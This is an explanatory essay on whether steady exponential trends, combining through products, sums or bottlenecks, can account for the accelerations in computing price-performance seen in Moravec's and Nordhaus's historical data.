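# Can interacting exponential trends explain the bends in long-run computing growth?

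## What the long-run computing curve shows and what counts as a bend

*Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, plots how much computing speed $1,000 bought between 1900 and 1997. It covers about 150 machines, from mechanical calculators through the relay and vacuum-tube computers of the 1940s to the personal computers of the 1990s. Over that span the speed that $1,000 bought rose more than a trillionfold, slowly until the Second World War, faster after it, and faster again from about 1980. Moravec took the upward curve as a sign of "an accelerating rate of innovation", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil explained it by one exponential trend feeding another.

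On an ordinary scale almost none of this history would be visible. If the best machine of 1997 stood a metre above the horizontal axis, every machine up to 1980 would lie less than a fifth of a millimetre above it. The graph therefore has a logarithmic vertical scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, and each major division is a thousandfold increase. A quantity that grows by the same proportion every year follows an exponential, y(t) = y₀e^(gt). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

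ln y(t) = ln y₀ + gt,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope g. A pure exponential is therefore straight on a logarithmic plot, and a line that curves upward is growing faster than any exponential.

The best-known straight line of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) plots transistor density since 1970 and finds that the growth rate has been roughly constant. Moravec's graph is broader. It starts about six decades before the first chips and tracks how much computing power a buyer gets for the money rather than the number of components.

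### Units and rates

The slope g is the growth rate, and the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by g. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The growth rate is therefore the natural logarithm of 1.49, or 0.40 per year, and the doubling time is 1.7 years. The annual percentage increase is larger than the growth rate, and the gap widens as growth gets faster. For example, a quantity that doubles every year gains 100% a year, but its growth rate is 0.69.

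Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys. The last machine in Moravec's data, a 1997 Gateway personal computer, ran at 350 MIPS and cost $2,950, or 119 MIPS per $1,000. Price-performance can improve even when prices rise. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much.

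MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two whole numbers. The VAX 11/780, a minicomputer that cost $200,000 in 1977, ran at 1 MIPS. The unit is crude, because an instruction can do more work on one processor design than on another. Anders Sandberg made this objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) and expected comparisons in MIPS to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Moravec replied that the figures for recent machines came from standard suites of test programs, which usually agreed to better than a factor of two. That agreement makes the figures for 1990s machines more credible, but it does not help us compare a 1990s computer with a desk calculator.

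For scientific and AI hardware, the usual unit is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) gives the example of the AMD RX 7600, a graphics card that performs 21.4 trillion operations per second and sold for about $270. At that price, $1,000 bought almost 80 trillion FLOP/s. Newer chips often work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) fixes the length at 32 bits, or about seven decimal digits, to keep the comparison fair.

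The choice of unit affects the growth rate as well as the level. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports estimates by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years, equivalent to doubling times of 1.7 and 2.3 years. A series that switches from MIPS to FLOP/s could therefore bend at the switch without any change in the machines.

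### Moravec's three rates

The graph's caption divides the century into three phases: a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, and faster growth since then, which had reached a thousandfold per decade by the late 1990s. Ten doublings give roughly a thousandfold gain and twenty give roughly a millionfold gain, so the doubling time was about four years in the first phase, two years in the second, and one year by the late 1990s. By these figures, the growth rate doubled around 1940 and doubled again late in the century.

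The growth rate of a thousandfold per decade applies to the end of the curve, not to the whole period after 1980. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) gave a doubling time of 18 months for the 1980s, or about a hundredfold gain over that decade. He wrote that performance in the late 1990s "seems to be doubling every 12 months", which would be about a thousandfold per decade.

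The same paper's appendix lists each machine's year, speed and cost in 1997 dollars, so these round numbers can be checked. The right-hand columns below come from comparing the machines in Moravec's data with the most speed per dollar at the start and end of each phase.

| Phase | Stated gain | Implied doubling time (growth rate per year) | Gain between best machines | Doubling time (growth rate per year) |
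|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 1940 | 1,000-fold | 4 years (0.17) | about 50-fold, 1900–1939 | 6.8 years (0.10) |
| 1940 to 1980 | 1,000,000-fold | 2 years (0.35) | about 5 million-fold, 1941–1980 | 1.8 years (0.39) |
| After 1980 | 1,000-fold per decade | 1 year (0.69) | about 6,000-fold, 1980–1997 | 1.4 years (0.51) |

The pre-war figure is the furthest off, partly because the caption compares the speed of calculators with that of people working by hand and leaves out cost. The gain is smaller when cost is included. The Millionaire, a Swiss mechanical calculator that stands for 1900 in the data, was slightly worse value than a human clerk, and the best machine of 1939 was only about 50 times better than the Millionaire. Other compilations also show small early gains. In *The Progress of Computing*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (2001) put the improvement over the whole century before the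 Second World War at perhaps a factor of ten, and AI Impacts describes growth before the 1940s as "ambiguous and small".

The yearly doubling of the 1990s is also hard to find among the best machines. They improved about as fast from 1980 to 1990 (doubling every 1.3 years) as from 1990 to 1997 (every 1.4 years). Measuring from a typical 1994 computer, at about 16 MIPS per $1,000, to the Gateway does give a doubling time of twelve months, but the Gateway is the only 1997 machine in the data.

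The two bends are probably not the same size. In the round numbers, the growth rate doubles at each bend, but among the best machines it nearly quadruples around 1940 and rises by only about 30% around 1980.

### Bends, jumps and smooth curves

A bend is a lasting change in the growth rate. Béla Nagy and J. Doyne Farmer of the Santa Fe Institute, with two co-authors, wrote this down as an equation for two straight lines that meet. In Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, the trend is

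ln y(t) = α + βt before a date τ, and
ln y(t) = α + βt + γ(t − τ) after it.

The growth rate is β up to the breakpoint τ and β + γ from then on. Moravec's stated rates for the wartime bend correspond to β = 0.17, γ = 0.17 and τ = 1940. Nordhaus's figures imply a much sharper bend, from a growth rate of 0.02 (a factor of ten in a century) to 0.44 (the 55% a year he found from 1940 to 2001).

The word "lasting" is there because price-performance grows unevenly. Within the 49-percent-a-year trend for AI chips, Epoch AI found growth of only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A plot of those three years has an obvious kink, but growth that comes from one product launch will probably level off before the next, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a new long-run rate.

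In a jump, the line moves up to a new level and then continues at any slope, possibly the old one. A very large jump occurred in the 1940s. Speed per dollar in Moravec's data rose about a thousandfold in the eight years between the Z3, a relay computer that Konrad Zuse completed in Berlin in 1941, and EDSAC, a vacuum-tube computer that began work at Cambridge in 1949. It then rose about 4,500-fold in the 31 years from EDSAC to the best machine of 1980, a TRS-80 home computer, which is a doubling every 2.6 years and a growth rate of 0.27.

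With the jump set aside, the growth rate goes from 0.10 before the war to 0.27 after it and 0.51 after 1980, so the late bend, which looked minor in the table, nearly doubles the rate. This result still depends on starting the post-war segment with EDSAC, which was cheap for its time. Starting instead with the UNIVAC I, a commercial machine of 1951, gives a post-war doubling time of 2.1 years. Nagy and colleagues quote a warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson that whoever picks the segments can tell almost any story with them, and the results from these few machines support it.

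The curve may also have no bends at all. Growth could instead be superexponential, meaning that its rate keeps rising and its doubling time keeps shrinking. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reports that the doubling time fell from two years to one over three decades. If that decline was smooth, the apparent bends at 1940 and 1980 come from fitting straight lines to a curve, and nothing special need have happened in either year.

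Whether growth is exponential or superexponential makes a large difference to forecasts. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits a superexponential curve by eye to Kurzweil's version of the graph, which gives a doubling time of 0.93 years for 2023 that shrinks thereafter. Extended to 2030, the curve gives a gain of roughly a thousandfold, compared with roughly tenfold for an ordinary exponential. Evidence from AI chips so far favors the slower forecast. Epoch AI puts the doubling time since 2023 between 1.4 and 2.3 years, though it measures the average across all spending rather than the best value on sale.

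### The question

The bends may result from steady trends acting on one another, or they may need a separate cause, such as a new invention, a change in spending or a flaw in the data. If the trends interact, the combined curve could steepen even though each ingredient of progress grows at a constant rate, and someone who measured those ingredients in 1970 could in principle have predicted the steepening of the 1980s. If the bends need separate causes, no such prediction was possible, and extending the curve means guessing when the next cause will arrive.

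In Moravec's account of the 1980s, computer workstations replaced the drafting boards of chip and computer designers, and the time needed to bring out a new generation of machines fell from two years to less than nine months. This was an interaction, because earlier progress in computing sped up later progress. Microcomputers also reached the consumer market in those years, and the industry became larger and more competitive, which looks more like a change in spending. The two are hard to separate because better computers helped create the larger market.

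The case for a separate cause is stronger for the 1940s. Moravec's data lists both ENIAC, an American computer built from vacuum tubes, and the Model 5, a relay computer from Bell Telephone Laboratories, under 1946. ENIAC offered about 730 times as much speed per dollar. Because the two machines came from the same country in the same year, a gradual build-up of knowledge or money is a poor explanation for the gap, while the switch from moving parts to electronics is a good one. The switch explains a jump in speed per dollar, but to explain the bend it would also have to explain why progress stayed faster afterward than it had been before, and it does not.

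Flaws in the data could matter most for the late bend, because the mix of machines changes just as the curve steepens. The early entries are mostly large institutional computers. By 1980 the best value was a TRS-80, which cost $1,200 and gave nearly four times as much speed per dollar as the CDC Cyber-205, a $9 million supercomputer from the following year. A computer architecture class at New York University supplied the data for 1987 to 1994 in Moravec's graph, and most of those entries are personal computers. Cheap small machines were a real gain for anyone who could use one, but a graph of supercomputers alone might bend much less.

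The answer affects the estimated date for hardware as powerful as the human brain. Moravec put the requirement at 100 million MIPS and expected it to be available for $1,000 in the 2020s. The 1997 Gateway was about twenty doublings short. Closing that gap would take until about 2017 if each doubling took one year, or about 2036 if each took two. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that he had once raised the requirement tenfold and cut the budget from $10,000 to $1,000, but still arrived at a date of about 2030 because data from the 1990s had made the curve steeper.

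## How reliable the historical record is and which curves fit it

A bend in the graph could come from the machines or from how they were measured. Nordhaus rebuilt the record independently enough to help distinguish the two in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), a revision of the 2001 paper. The study covers 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, and compares each with a person working by hand. One unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

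No single test works for both an adding machine and a modern processor. Most commercial machines before the war could only add, so Nordhaus used addition time until about 1944. For older machines that could do more, there was a formula of Moravec's that treats computing power as information delivered per second:

power = (6 + log₂ memory + ½ word length) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

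The second bracket is the average time per operation when there are seven additions for each multiplication, which is about 16 seconds for the person with a pencil. Computers from the mid-1940s to the early 1970s are rated with a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND, which gives memory more weight and includes the time spent on input and output. Later computers are rated first in MIPS and then with suites of test programs that include chess, data compression and particle physics. Conversion factors combine all these measures into one index, on which the VAX 11/780 is about 150 million times as fast as a person.

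Moravec divided speed by purchase price, while Nordhaus estimated the cost of owning and running a machine, assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year.

Computing has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the measure. In the detailed figures, which differ slightly from that summary, speed rose by a factor of about 2 trillion, computing per dollar by 7 trillion, and computing relative to the cost of an hour's labor by 73 trillion.

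To find when this happened, Nordhaus fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of cost, letting the slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that.

| Period | Growth rate of computing per dollar (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.006 | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 0.43 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 0.36 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 | 3.2 years |
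| 1985–1995 | 0.74 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 | 1.1 years |

Two of the changes, in 1945 and 1985, are accelerations far too large to be noise. A separate search for the single most likely break put it in 1944, although the neighboring years fit almost as well. Comparing growth after 1985 with only the decade before it exaggerates the later bend, because that decade was unusually slow, for reasons Nordhaus could not explain. The growth rate averaged 0.36 from 1945 to 1985 and 0.67 from 1985 to 2006, so it nearly doubled, much as it did among the best machines in Moravec's data once the jump to electronics is excluded.

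### The small gains before the war

Nordhaus found a tenfold pre-war gain, a hundredth of Moravec's thousandfold. Leaving out cost, as Moravec's caption does, does not account for the whole difference, because even the best pre-war machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

Evidence from the time supports the same conclusion. In 1909 the Burroughs company compared the speed of a clerk paid eight dollars a week with and without its adding machine. The clerk took nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half by machine, which is six times as fast. Burroughs was advertising its own product, so it had no reason to understate the advantage.

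These early numbers are still poor. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered only 12 reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. An error of that size cannot explain a hundredfold difference, but it matters a good deal for a growth rate close to zero. I would trust the finding that pre-war progress was slow but put little weight on the exact figure of 0.006.

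In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999), the Microsoft database researcher Jim Gray divided the century differently. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after 1985, which correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.69 per year. Doubling every seven years gives about a 50-fold gain from 1900 to 1940, as the best machines in Moravec's data show. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because Moravec was one of Gray's three sources.

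Gray's first bend comes more than a decade after Nordhaus's, at the arrival of transistors. This may be partly because a single line from 1890 to 1960 spreads the wartime jump over seventy years. Gray attributed the yearly doubling of performance since 1985 to hardware improving by 60% a year and software by 40%. Hardware improving by 60% a year has a continuous growth rate of 0.47 and doubles in about a year and a half, so counting the software gains as hardware gains makes the late bend too large.

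### What can create a false bend

The hand-calculation baseline depends on the person's speed and the aid used, but it affects only the earliest part of the curve. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion abacus user beat the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in four rounds out of five. Nordhaus infers from this that the champion was about four and a half times as fast as manual calculation. The lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence required a speed only about 10% above manual. Using the champion as the baseline would remove most of the tenfold pre-war gain and make the wartime bend look sharper, while using an unusually slow clerk would make it look milder.

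The bend could not disappear, though. For growth before the war to match the rate of 0.36 in the four decades after it, computing per dollar would have had to improve about ten-million-fold between 1900 and 1945. Even Moravec's estimate is only a thousandfold.

Changing benchmarks are a more serious worry because both bends fall close to a change of test. The index switches from addition time to broader measures in about 1944 and adds the first modern test program in 1984. Nordhaus checked for drift by having a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times by the chained index, so chaining the tests added almost no spurious growth over the whole span.

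The check compares only the two ends of the chain, so it would miss errors in the middle that cancel out, such as one test understating progress for a decade and the next overstating it by the same amount. Knight's formula, for example, gives higher scores for more memory, and memory grew quickly in the 1950s and 1960s. Dropping the formula in the early 1970s may therefore have contributed to the slow decade that makes the change in 1985 look so large. Modern tests also disagree. From 1992 to 2002, a suite called WorldBench showed growth of 0.52 a year in performance per dollar, while Nordhaus's index showed 0.62. The late bend is smaller at the lower rate but does not disappear.

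Price deflators, the indexes that convert old prices into today's money, matter less. Measuring against wages instead of general prices raises the total gain tenfold, but over 156 years that adds only 0.015 to the annual growth rate. A graph in dollars not adjusted for inflation would steepen slightly whenever inflation fell. A drop from 7% to 3% a year would raise the apparent growth rate by about 0.04.

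The choice of what to price makes a larger difference. The US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell by about 19% a year from 1969 to 2004, while Nordhaus's cost of computing fell by 51% a year over almost the same period. One reason is that computers came to do much more than compute. A Dell that sold for $809 in late 2005 contained a processor priced at $218, and most of the rest went on the disk drive, case, software and so on. A series that switched from the price of whole computers to the price of processors would therefore bend upward at the switch.

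The choice of machines is the most likely source of a false late bend. In Nordhaus's data, the median machine of the 1980s had half the memory of the median machine of the 1970s because the sample included more small computers, which were often better value. An IBM supercomputer from 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer from 2004. Two years of progress explain perhaps a threefold difference, which leaves a gap of about tenfold. If a sample moved from large machines to small ones over ten years, with a fourfold gap in value like the one between the Cyber-205 and the TRS-80, that shift alone would raise the measured annual growth rate by 0.14, compared with a total late bend of 0.31 in Nordhaus's averages.

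Plotting only record machines avoids the problem of a shifting median but makes the line sensitive to missing machines. If historians have found a minority of the early models and nearly all the later ones, the early records in the data lie below the true ones, and the line appears to jump when coverage improves. Records can also pass from one class of machine to another, as they did when home computers overtook mainframes on value.

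Supercomputers by themselves still improved quickly. The fastest machine in the world went from 59.7 billion operations a second in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006, a growth rate of 0.63. These figures measure speed, not speed per dollar, and some of the increase came from using more processors (the 2006 machine had 131,072). The increase is evidence that the fast growth of the 1990s was not confined to cheap computers, but it does not show how much of the bend in price-performance is real.

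### Tuomi's attack and Kurzweil's reply

In 2002 Ilkka Tuomi went further in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, arguing that the familiar exponential trends had never existed in the form people claimed. Part of the argument is that Gordon Moore never gave the 18-month doubling time that textbooks attribute to him. Moore predicted that the number of components per chip would double every year, and later every two years. Tuomi is right about the misquotation, but it has little bearing on how fast the machines improved.

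Tuomi's data on Intel's processors are good evidence that transistor counts did not double at regular intervals, but the long-run average was still close to one doubling every two years. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip, and every 54 months within the early Pentium families. The 54-month figure covers only a few years, and the count rose sharply soon afterward, when Intel began to put more memory on the processor chip. Between 1971 and 2000, the count grew from 2,250 to 42 million, an average doubling time of 24.5 months. A prediction of one doubling every two years would have overshot the 2000 count by about a quarter.

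Tuomi also showed that the MIPS ratings of Intel's processors rose only about tenfold in their first ten years and then did not change for three and a half years after 1982. This is a fair objection to the claim that every chip's speed doubles every 18 months, but not to claims about price-performance, which can rise through falling prices or a switch to another manufacturer's machines.

The strongest evidence concerns quality-adjusted prices, which economists calculate by estimating what a computer of fixed capabilities would cost in successive years. Studies available around 1990 estimated that these prices fell by 20 to 30% a year. Tuomi converted this into a halving every 45 or 32 months by mistakenly treating each percentage fall in price as an equal percentage rise in performance per dollar. Prices falling by 20% a year actually halve in 37 months, and at 30% a year they halve in 23.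 Both are still slower than halving every 18 months, so Tuomi's conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form. For microprocessors alone, Tuomi cites a fall of 35% a year from 1985 to 1996, which means halving every 19 months.

One set of Tuomi's numbers supports the late bend. The economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that quality-adjusted desktop prices fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% from 1989 to 1994, and 41% from 1994 to 1999. The halving time dropped from 42 months to 20 and then to 16. Every machine in that series is a desktop, so a shift from mainframes to personal computers cannot explain the faster decline. I think this is the best evidence that at least part of the late bend is real. It is not conclusive, because different estimation methods give very different answers for the late 1990s. Another economist, Ariel Pakes, put the decline from 1995 to 2000 at only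 about 17% a year.

Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post by Rieber and a co-author, quotes his central point. If Tuomi were correct, Kurzweil wrote, the quarter-MIPS computer costing several million dollars that he used at MIT in 1967 and the 1,000-MIPS computer he had recently bought for $2,000 "never really existed".

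The example does show that progress was enormous. Taking "several million" as three million, speed per dollar rose six-million-fold in 36 years, a doubling every 19 months even before correcting for inflation. But Tuomi had denied that the doubling was regular, not that progress was large, and two machines cannot show regularity because curves of almost any shape can pass through two points. Kurzweil also accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology improves linearly, which Tuomi had not claimed.

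Rieber concludes that Tuomi used "exponential" in the strict sense and Kurzweil in a very loose one, which seems right to me. The loose sense doesn't help here because it means only that growth was fast, so a curve with a bend still counts as exponential and the bend needs no explanation. Aspects of information technology also don't all behave alike. The capacity of DRAM chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, but after 1998 it only doubled every two years.

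### Four curves through six records

Statistical tests can replace some of this argument about words. Nagy and colleagues used six series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had compiled at MIT, two each for information storage, communication bandwidth and computing speed. In each pair, one series measures performance per dollar, in constant 2004 dollars, and the other measures it on its own or per unit of volume. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The computing series run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and include only record-setting machines.

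Koh and Magee fitted straight lines to the logarithms, assuming that the errors were independent. In long historical series, errors usually come in runs. A good design influences its successors, so if one machine lies above the trend, the next probably will too. *does economic history point toward a singularity*, a forum discussion of economic growth, describes how fitting the wrong curve also produces runs of errors. If population keeps growing, an S-curve that levels off in 1950 will be too low in every later year. Treating each of those years as independent evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. Nagy and colleagues therefore let errors be correlated, with the correlation decreasing exponentially with the time between two machines.

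They then fitted four curves to each series.

| Curve | Growth rate | Doubling time | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: ln y = α + βt | β | constant | 4 |
| Two-piece exponential | β, then β + γ | changes once | 6 |
| Double exponential: ln y = ζ + e^(η + θt) | θe^(η + θt) | shrinks by a fixed percentage each year | 5 |
| Power function: ln y = (1/λ) ln(1 + λ(α + βt)) | β / (1 + λ(α + βt)) | shrinks by a fixed amount each year, if λ is negative | 5 |

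Two of the parameters in each case describe the errors. The power function becomes an ordinary exponential as λ approaches zero. When λ is negative, the denominator of its growth rate falls steadily to zero, and the growth rate becomes infinite at a finite date. The curve must stop being valid before this singularity. The double exponential, which Kurzweil derived from growing knowledge and growing resources, has no finite-time singularity.

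Moravec's round figures show how the power function and the double exponential differ. Suppose the doubling time was four years in 1920 and two years in 1960. On the power function, it falls by another two years over the next forty and reaches zero in 2000. On the double exponential, it halves again and reaches one year in 2000, as Moravec reported. But the data on the machines behind these round figures have one large bend and one small one, which look more like a single break than a smooth acceleration.

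Nagy and colleagues could reject the plain exponential in all six series. The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant in each, and a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, always favored the two-piece curve. The second test is a little shaky. If there is no bend, its date has no meaning, so the usual significance levels do not strictly apply. The six results are also not independent, because the series come in overlapping pairs.

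Nagy and colleagues compared the other three curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit and penalizes each parameter. The two-piece exponential beat the power function in five of six series, and the double exponential did worse than the power function in four, but the differences were too small to rank the curves. The singularity dates were too uncertain to be meaningful.

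Rejecting the exponential does not show that growth kept accelerating after the war, which both smooth curves require. The series begins with mechanical calculators, and the switch to electronics alone could be enough to rule out an exponential. Nordhaus's figures suggest that growth did not keep accelerating. The growth rate fell for four decades after 1945, then more than tripled, then fell again. A smooth curve can still pass close to all those points, because the deviations are small beside a trillionfold rise, but it misses these changes in the growth rate.

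The curves agree closely over the past but diverge widely after it, so comparing their projections with later data tests them better than checking how closely they fit the historical record. In one such test, the newsletter *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that computing per $1,000 in 2023 was about a hundredth of what Kurzweil had projected.

### Why a good fit does not identify the cause

Computing grew superexponentially over the long run, as Kurzweil's explanation predicts. This does little to support the explanation, because quite different processes can produce the same curve.

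Nagy and colleagues derive the power function without any interaction between trends. They suppose that an innovation has many separate requirements and arrives only when the last one is ready. Its arrival time is then the largest of many random times, and statisticians have shown that such maxima usually follow one of three standard distributions. If cost depends on how improbable it was for the innovation to have arrived by a given date, the power function follows, and one of the three distributions gives it a negative λ. This may not be the right model of computing, but it yields the same equation without requiring better computers to speed up research.

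*Discovering a Regularity* (2019) also finds a superexponential trend in small arms, lasting about 800 years from bows to modern rifles. Crossbows did not help anyone design muskets the way computers help engineers design computers, so superexponential growth does not require that kind of feedback. However, the example is weakened because the trend is in a composite measure whose formula the study derived from the historical data. Projectile energy, a simpler measure, followed no such trend.

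Even a straight line on a log plot can have more than one cause. Under Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If total production grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as production to the power −w, then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is also an exponential in time. The effects of production experience and time therefore cannot be told apart while production grows at a steady rate. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that the two laws performed almost equally well on real data for this reason.

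One respectable view is that individual technologies don't accelerate. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) holds that each technology improves at its own constant exponential rate over the long term, and that apparent S-curves are short segments of a noisy line. Its evidence includes work by Nordhaus and by Koh and Magee, whose data contains the bends, so the claim can be right only if "a technology" means something narrower than computing. Vacuum tubes and microprocessors, for example, might each have improved at a constant rate while progress in computing as a whole sped up.

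Data on the supposed causes might decide between these possibilities, but better curve-fitting will not. Annual figures for research spending and chip production would show whether either accelerated before the bends or only afterward. With records of how long engineers took to design each generation of machines, researchers could test whether computers were speeding up their own improvement. Separate price-performance series for relays, tubes, transistors and chips would show whether the growth rate changed within a technology or only when one technology replaced another.

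The existing record already narrows the possible explanations for the late bend. Nordhaus points out that computers progressed rapidly for three decades up to 2006 with the same basic architecture and with microprocessors descended from Intel's first, the 4004 of 1971. No new kind of machine arrived in 1985 the way electronic computers had in the 1940s.

Chip prices, however, did collapse at about that time. Moore later said, in an account Tuomi quotes, that the industry had built factories for a boom, that demand turned out to be about a third of what customers had predicted, and that Intel shut about a dozen plants. A glut can lower computer prices for a year or two without lowering production costs. Data on manufacturing costs in the 1980s, rather than selling prices, would show how much of the bend began with the glut.

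## When a combination of steady exponentials bends and when it does not

A chip glut would be a separate cause of the late bend. Alternatively, the only change in the 1980s may have been in the balance between trends that had been running steadily for decades. Whether steady trends can produce a bend depends on how they combine.

### Products, sums and bottlenecks

Suppose the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the speed of each transistor doubles every four, and the chip's performance is the product of the two. Taking logarithms gives

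ln Y = ln y₁ + ln y₂,

so the growth rates add. Here they come to 0.35 + 0.17 = 0.52 per year, a doubling every 16 months. Both rates are constant, so their total is constant too, and the line for the chip is steeper than the line for either ingredient but just as straight. Division works the same way. Performance per dollar grows at the rate of performance minus the rate of price.

Annual growth rates compound rather than add, so Gray's 60% a year for hardware and 40% for software combine to 124% a year, more than the yearly doubling they were meant to explain. A product of exponential trends can bend only if a factor's growth rate changes or the series starts to count a factor it used to leave out.

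Sums behave differently because the growth rate of a total is the average of the component rates, weighted by each component's share. If a slow trend grows at 0.1 and a fast one at 0.5, the total grows at 0.14 when the fast trend makes up a tenth of it, at 0.30 when it makes up half, and at 0.46 when it makes up nine tenths. The fast trend gains share every year, so the total's growth rate rises toward a limit of 0.5 even though both component rates stay constant.

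Adding more steady trends cannot undo the curve. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016), a paper on how people discount the future, includes a lemma that the sum of a log-convex function and a strictly log-convex function is strictly log-convex. A function is log-convex if its logarithm never curves downward, and strictly log-convex if its logarithm always curves upward. A pure exponential is log-convex, so the growth rate of a sum of steady trends can never fall.

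Steps that follow one another bend the line the other way. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a program helps only as far as that part takes up time. If a fraction p of the running time becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Making 90% of a program a thousand times faster makes the whole less than ten times faster, because the other 10% takes as long as before.

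Processors and memory are a real pair of such steps. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled every two years, a total gain of about 60,000-fold. The rate at which main memory delivers data grew only 1.6-fold every two years, or about 100-fold in total.

A program might start out spending 90% of its time on arithmetic and 10% waiting for memory, with each step improving at its own constant rate. In this example, the program's speed grows at a rate of 0.52 per year at first and 0.24 after twenty years. Memory takes up half the running time after seven years and 98% after twenty. By then the processor is 60,000 times faster, but the program is only about 1,100 times faster. The running time is a sum of two shrinking exponentials, which curves upward on a logarithmic plot. Speed is the reciprocal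 of running time, so it curves downward.

William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1995. They wrote, as quoted by Gholami and colleagues, that "the difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially." The effect shows up in running times. On an Intel processor, the language model GPT-2 took much longer to run than BERT-Base, a model of similar size that needs about as much arithmetic, because GPT-2 produces text one piece at a time and moves far more data per operation. The gap is still widening. Between Nvidia's A100 and B200 chips, arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

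The calculation overstates the slowdown if people can work around the slow step. Programmers can save memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, which cuts memory use by up to a factor of five for 20% more arithmetic. They can also choose different problems. In 1988 John Gustafson objected to Amdahl's argument on the grounds that people use faster machines for bigger jobs, in which the part that cannot be sped up often takes up a smaller share of the running time.

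Replacing the slow step altogether may matter most. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the US economy as a chain of tasks that firms can assign to people or machines. They estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. The figure is rough because it rests partly on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms automated each year.

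### One formula for every case

Economists use a single formula that covers all these cases, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form:

Y = (y₁^ρ + y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

The power ρ measures how easily one component can stand in for another.

| ρ | How the components combine | Path of the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| +∞ | Only the largest counts | Jumps up to the faster rate when the trends cross |
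| 1 | They add | Rises gradually to the fastest rate |
| 0 | They multiply | Constant |
| −1 | They are speeds of successive steps | Falls gradually to the slowest rate |
| −∞ | Only the smallest counts | Drops to the slower rate when the trends cross |

To find the bend, define each component's share as sᵢ = yᵢ^ρ / (y₁^ρ + y₂^ρ + …). For ρ = 1 this is its share of the total, and for ρ = −1 it is its share of the running time. Differentiating ln Y gives the growth rate

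G = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …,

a weighted average for every value of ρ. The shares change as the components grow. Differentiating ln sᵢ shows that each share changes at the rate

dsᵢ/dt = ρ sᵢ (gᵢ − G).

If ρ is positive, components that grow faster than average gain share, and if ρ is negative they lose it. Putting this into the derivative of G gives

dG/dt = ρ × [s₁(g₁ − G)² + s₂(g₂ − G)² + …].

The bracketed term is the share-weighted variance of the component growth rates. It is never negative, so the direction of any bend depends only on the sign of ρ.

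The formula as written has no finite limit as ρ approaches 0. If the components have weights that add up to one, the limit is the product of the components, each raised to the power of its weight. With two equal weights, this is the square root of the product, which grows at the average of the two rates, not their sum. Either growth rate gives a straight line on a log scale.

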